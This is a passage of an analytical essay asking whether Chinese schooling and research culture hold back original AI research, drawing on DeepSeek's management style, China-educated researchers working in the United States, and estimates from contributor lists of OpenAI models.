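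Japan's record shows that recognition can come very late. Five Japanese scientists had won Nobel Prizes by the end of 1999, and more than 20 people born in Japan have won them since. Several of those prizes honoured work, such as the lithium-ion battery and the blue light-emitting diode, done from the 1970s to the early 1990s, when foreigners often called Japan a nation of imitators. But Japan did not overtake the United States, so catching up does not guarantee that a country will lead.

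These cases took decades, but AI moves much faster. The field recognised the transformer's importance within two or three years, so lack of time will stop being a plausible explanation sooner. If the next six founding results all come from outside China, neither chance nor a late start will plausibly explain the gap. According to Nathan Lambert, some technical leaders in Chinese laboratories doubt that change is near.

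### DeepSeek's way of working

DeepSeek allows a comparison within China because its researchers took the same examinations and live in the same culture as their rivals, but work under different management. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek's Secret to Success* argues that hierarchy and tight control, the norm in Chinese technology companies, stifle creativity and discourage people from solving problems independently. DeepSeek kept its staff to about 150, gave managers a small role, and organised research much as a university would.

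Liang told his interviewer in 2024 that the company does not assign roles in advance. Researchers bring their own ideas, he said, and anyone who wants to test one can use the company's chips without asking for approval. Managers step in only when an idea shows promise, to give it people and computing power. Latent attention went through both stages, and the early testing would have been much harder at a company that allots its chips to planned products.

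Poo wants to copy this in universities. According to CSET's summary of the interview, he proposes scholarships for small teams of young, ambitious researchers who would work largely without supervision. The proposal fits the evidence on incentives, since such teams would be free of paper targets for a while. But DeepSeek's young staff had computing power as well as freedom. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind the company, owned 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before DeepSeek became well known. According to discussion notes published by Momentum Asia, a business research firm, a good research culture depends on sufficient funding and a long-term vision, and DeepSeek and ByteDance could both afford one because their parent businesses made money. A scholarship that paid for people but not for computing would reproduce only part of what DeepSeek had.

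DeepSeek is also a single company, and people noticed its management because it succeeded. Other small, unsupervised teams may have failed without anyone writing about them. DeepSeek is good evidence that Chinese schooling and culture allow original methods, but weaker evidence of how often teams like its own would produce them.

### Researchers who left

The most useful comparison is with China-educated researchers in the United States. They had the same schooling as their former classmates in Beijing and Hangzhou, but they work for different employers, with more chips and a different reward system.

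Some researchers schooled in China have clearly opened new lines of research abroad, so schooling cannot be the whole cause of any gap. One example is Yao's ReAct. Another is a new way of generating images that Yang Song, who earned his first degree at Tsinghua, published with Stefano Ermon at Stanford in 2019. Their program learns how to change a noisy picture to make it look more like a real one, then makes such changes step by step, starting from pure noise. This work became one of the two main sources of diffusion models, the technique used in most image generators of the following years. Both results were new, and researchers outside the original groups built on them.

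Examples show that such work is possible but not how common it is. As a rough check on the rate, two of the 21 people OpenAI listed as foundational contributors to o1 had first degrees from China. Whether that is low depends on the comparison group. About 15% of the contributors to GPT-5 had at least one Chinese degree. If China-educated people made up 15% of the candidates for the o1 list, about three would be expected on it, and two or fewer would appear by chance 37% of the time. But the Paulson Institute estimated that 38% of the top AI researchers at American organisations came from China. At that share, about eight would be expected, and two or fewer would appear only about 0.4% of the time.

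The 15% figure is the better benchmark because it describes the same company, while the 38% figure describes conference authors, many of them students and professors. It does not explain why China-educated researchers are scarcer at OpenAI than at conferences. They may prefer universities, visas may make it harder for them to change jobs, or the company may choose fewer of them. One list of 21 people is not enough to tell these explanations apart. Testing them properly would require the founding results of many laboratories and the educational histories of everyone who worked there.

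Emigrants also differ from the people who stay. American universities choose doctoral students partly on research experience and recommendation letters, which may reveal originality better than exams do. People willing to move to another continent at 22 may also be more willing to take risks in research. If Chinese schooling lowered everyone's originality by half a standard deviation, and the most original third then went abroad, those emigrants would have started about 1.1 standard deviations above the national average and would still be about 0.6 above that original average. Their success would not show that the schooling was harmless. They have also had five or more years of American doctoral training, which may have undone any harm from their earlier schooling.

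The evidence from emigrants therefore rules out the claim that Chinese schooling prevents original work, but it does not rule out a smaller effect.

American visa policy may help separate the effect of the laboratories from the effect of who leaves. An order from Donald Trump's first term bars some Chinese graduate students because of the institutions they come from, regardless of their ability. Some of those it stopped had probably already won places at American universities. Comparing their later research with that of similar students who were allowed to go would hold schooling and selection roughly constant. A rising share of China-educated researchers also stay home, which offers another test. If Chinese laboratories used to lack originality because the most original people left, their work should become noticeably more original over the next few years, even if schools, incentives and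 the supply of chips stay the same.
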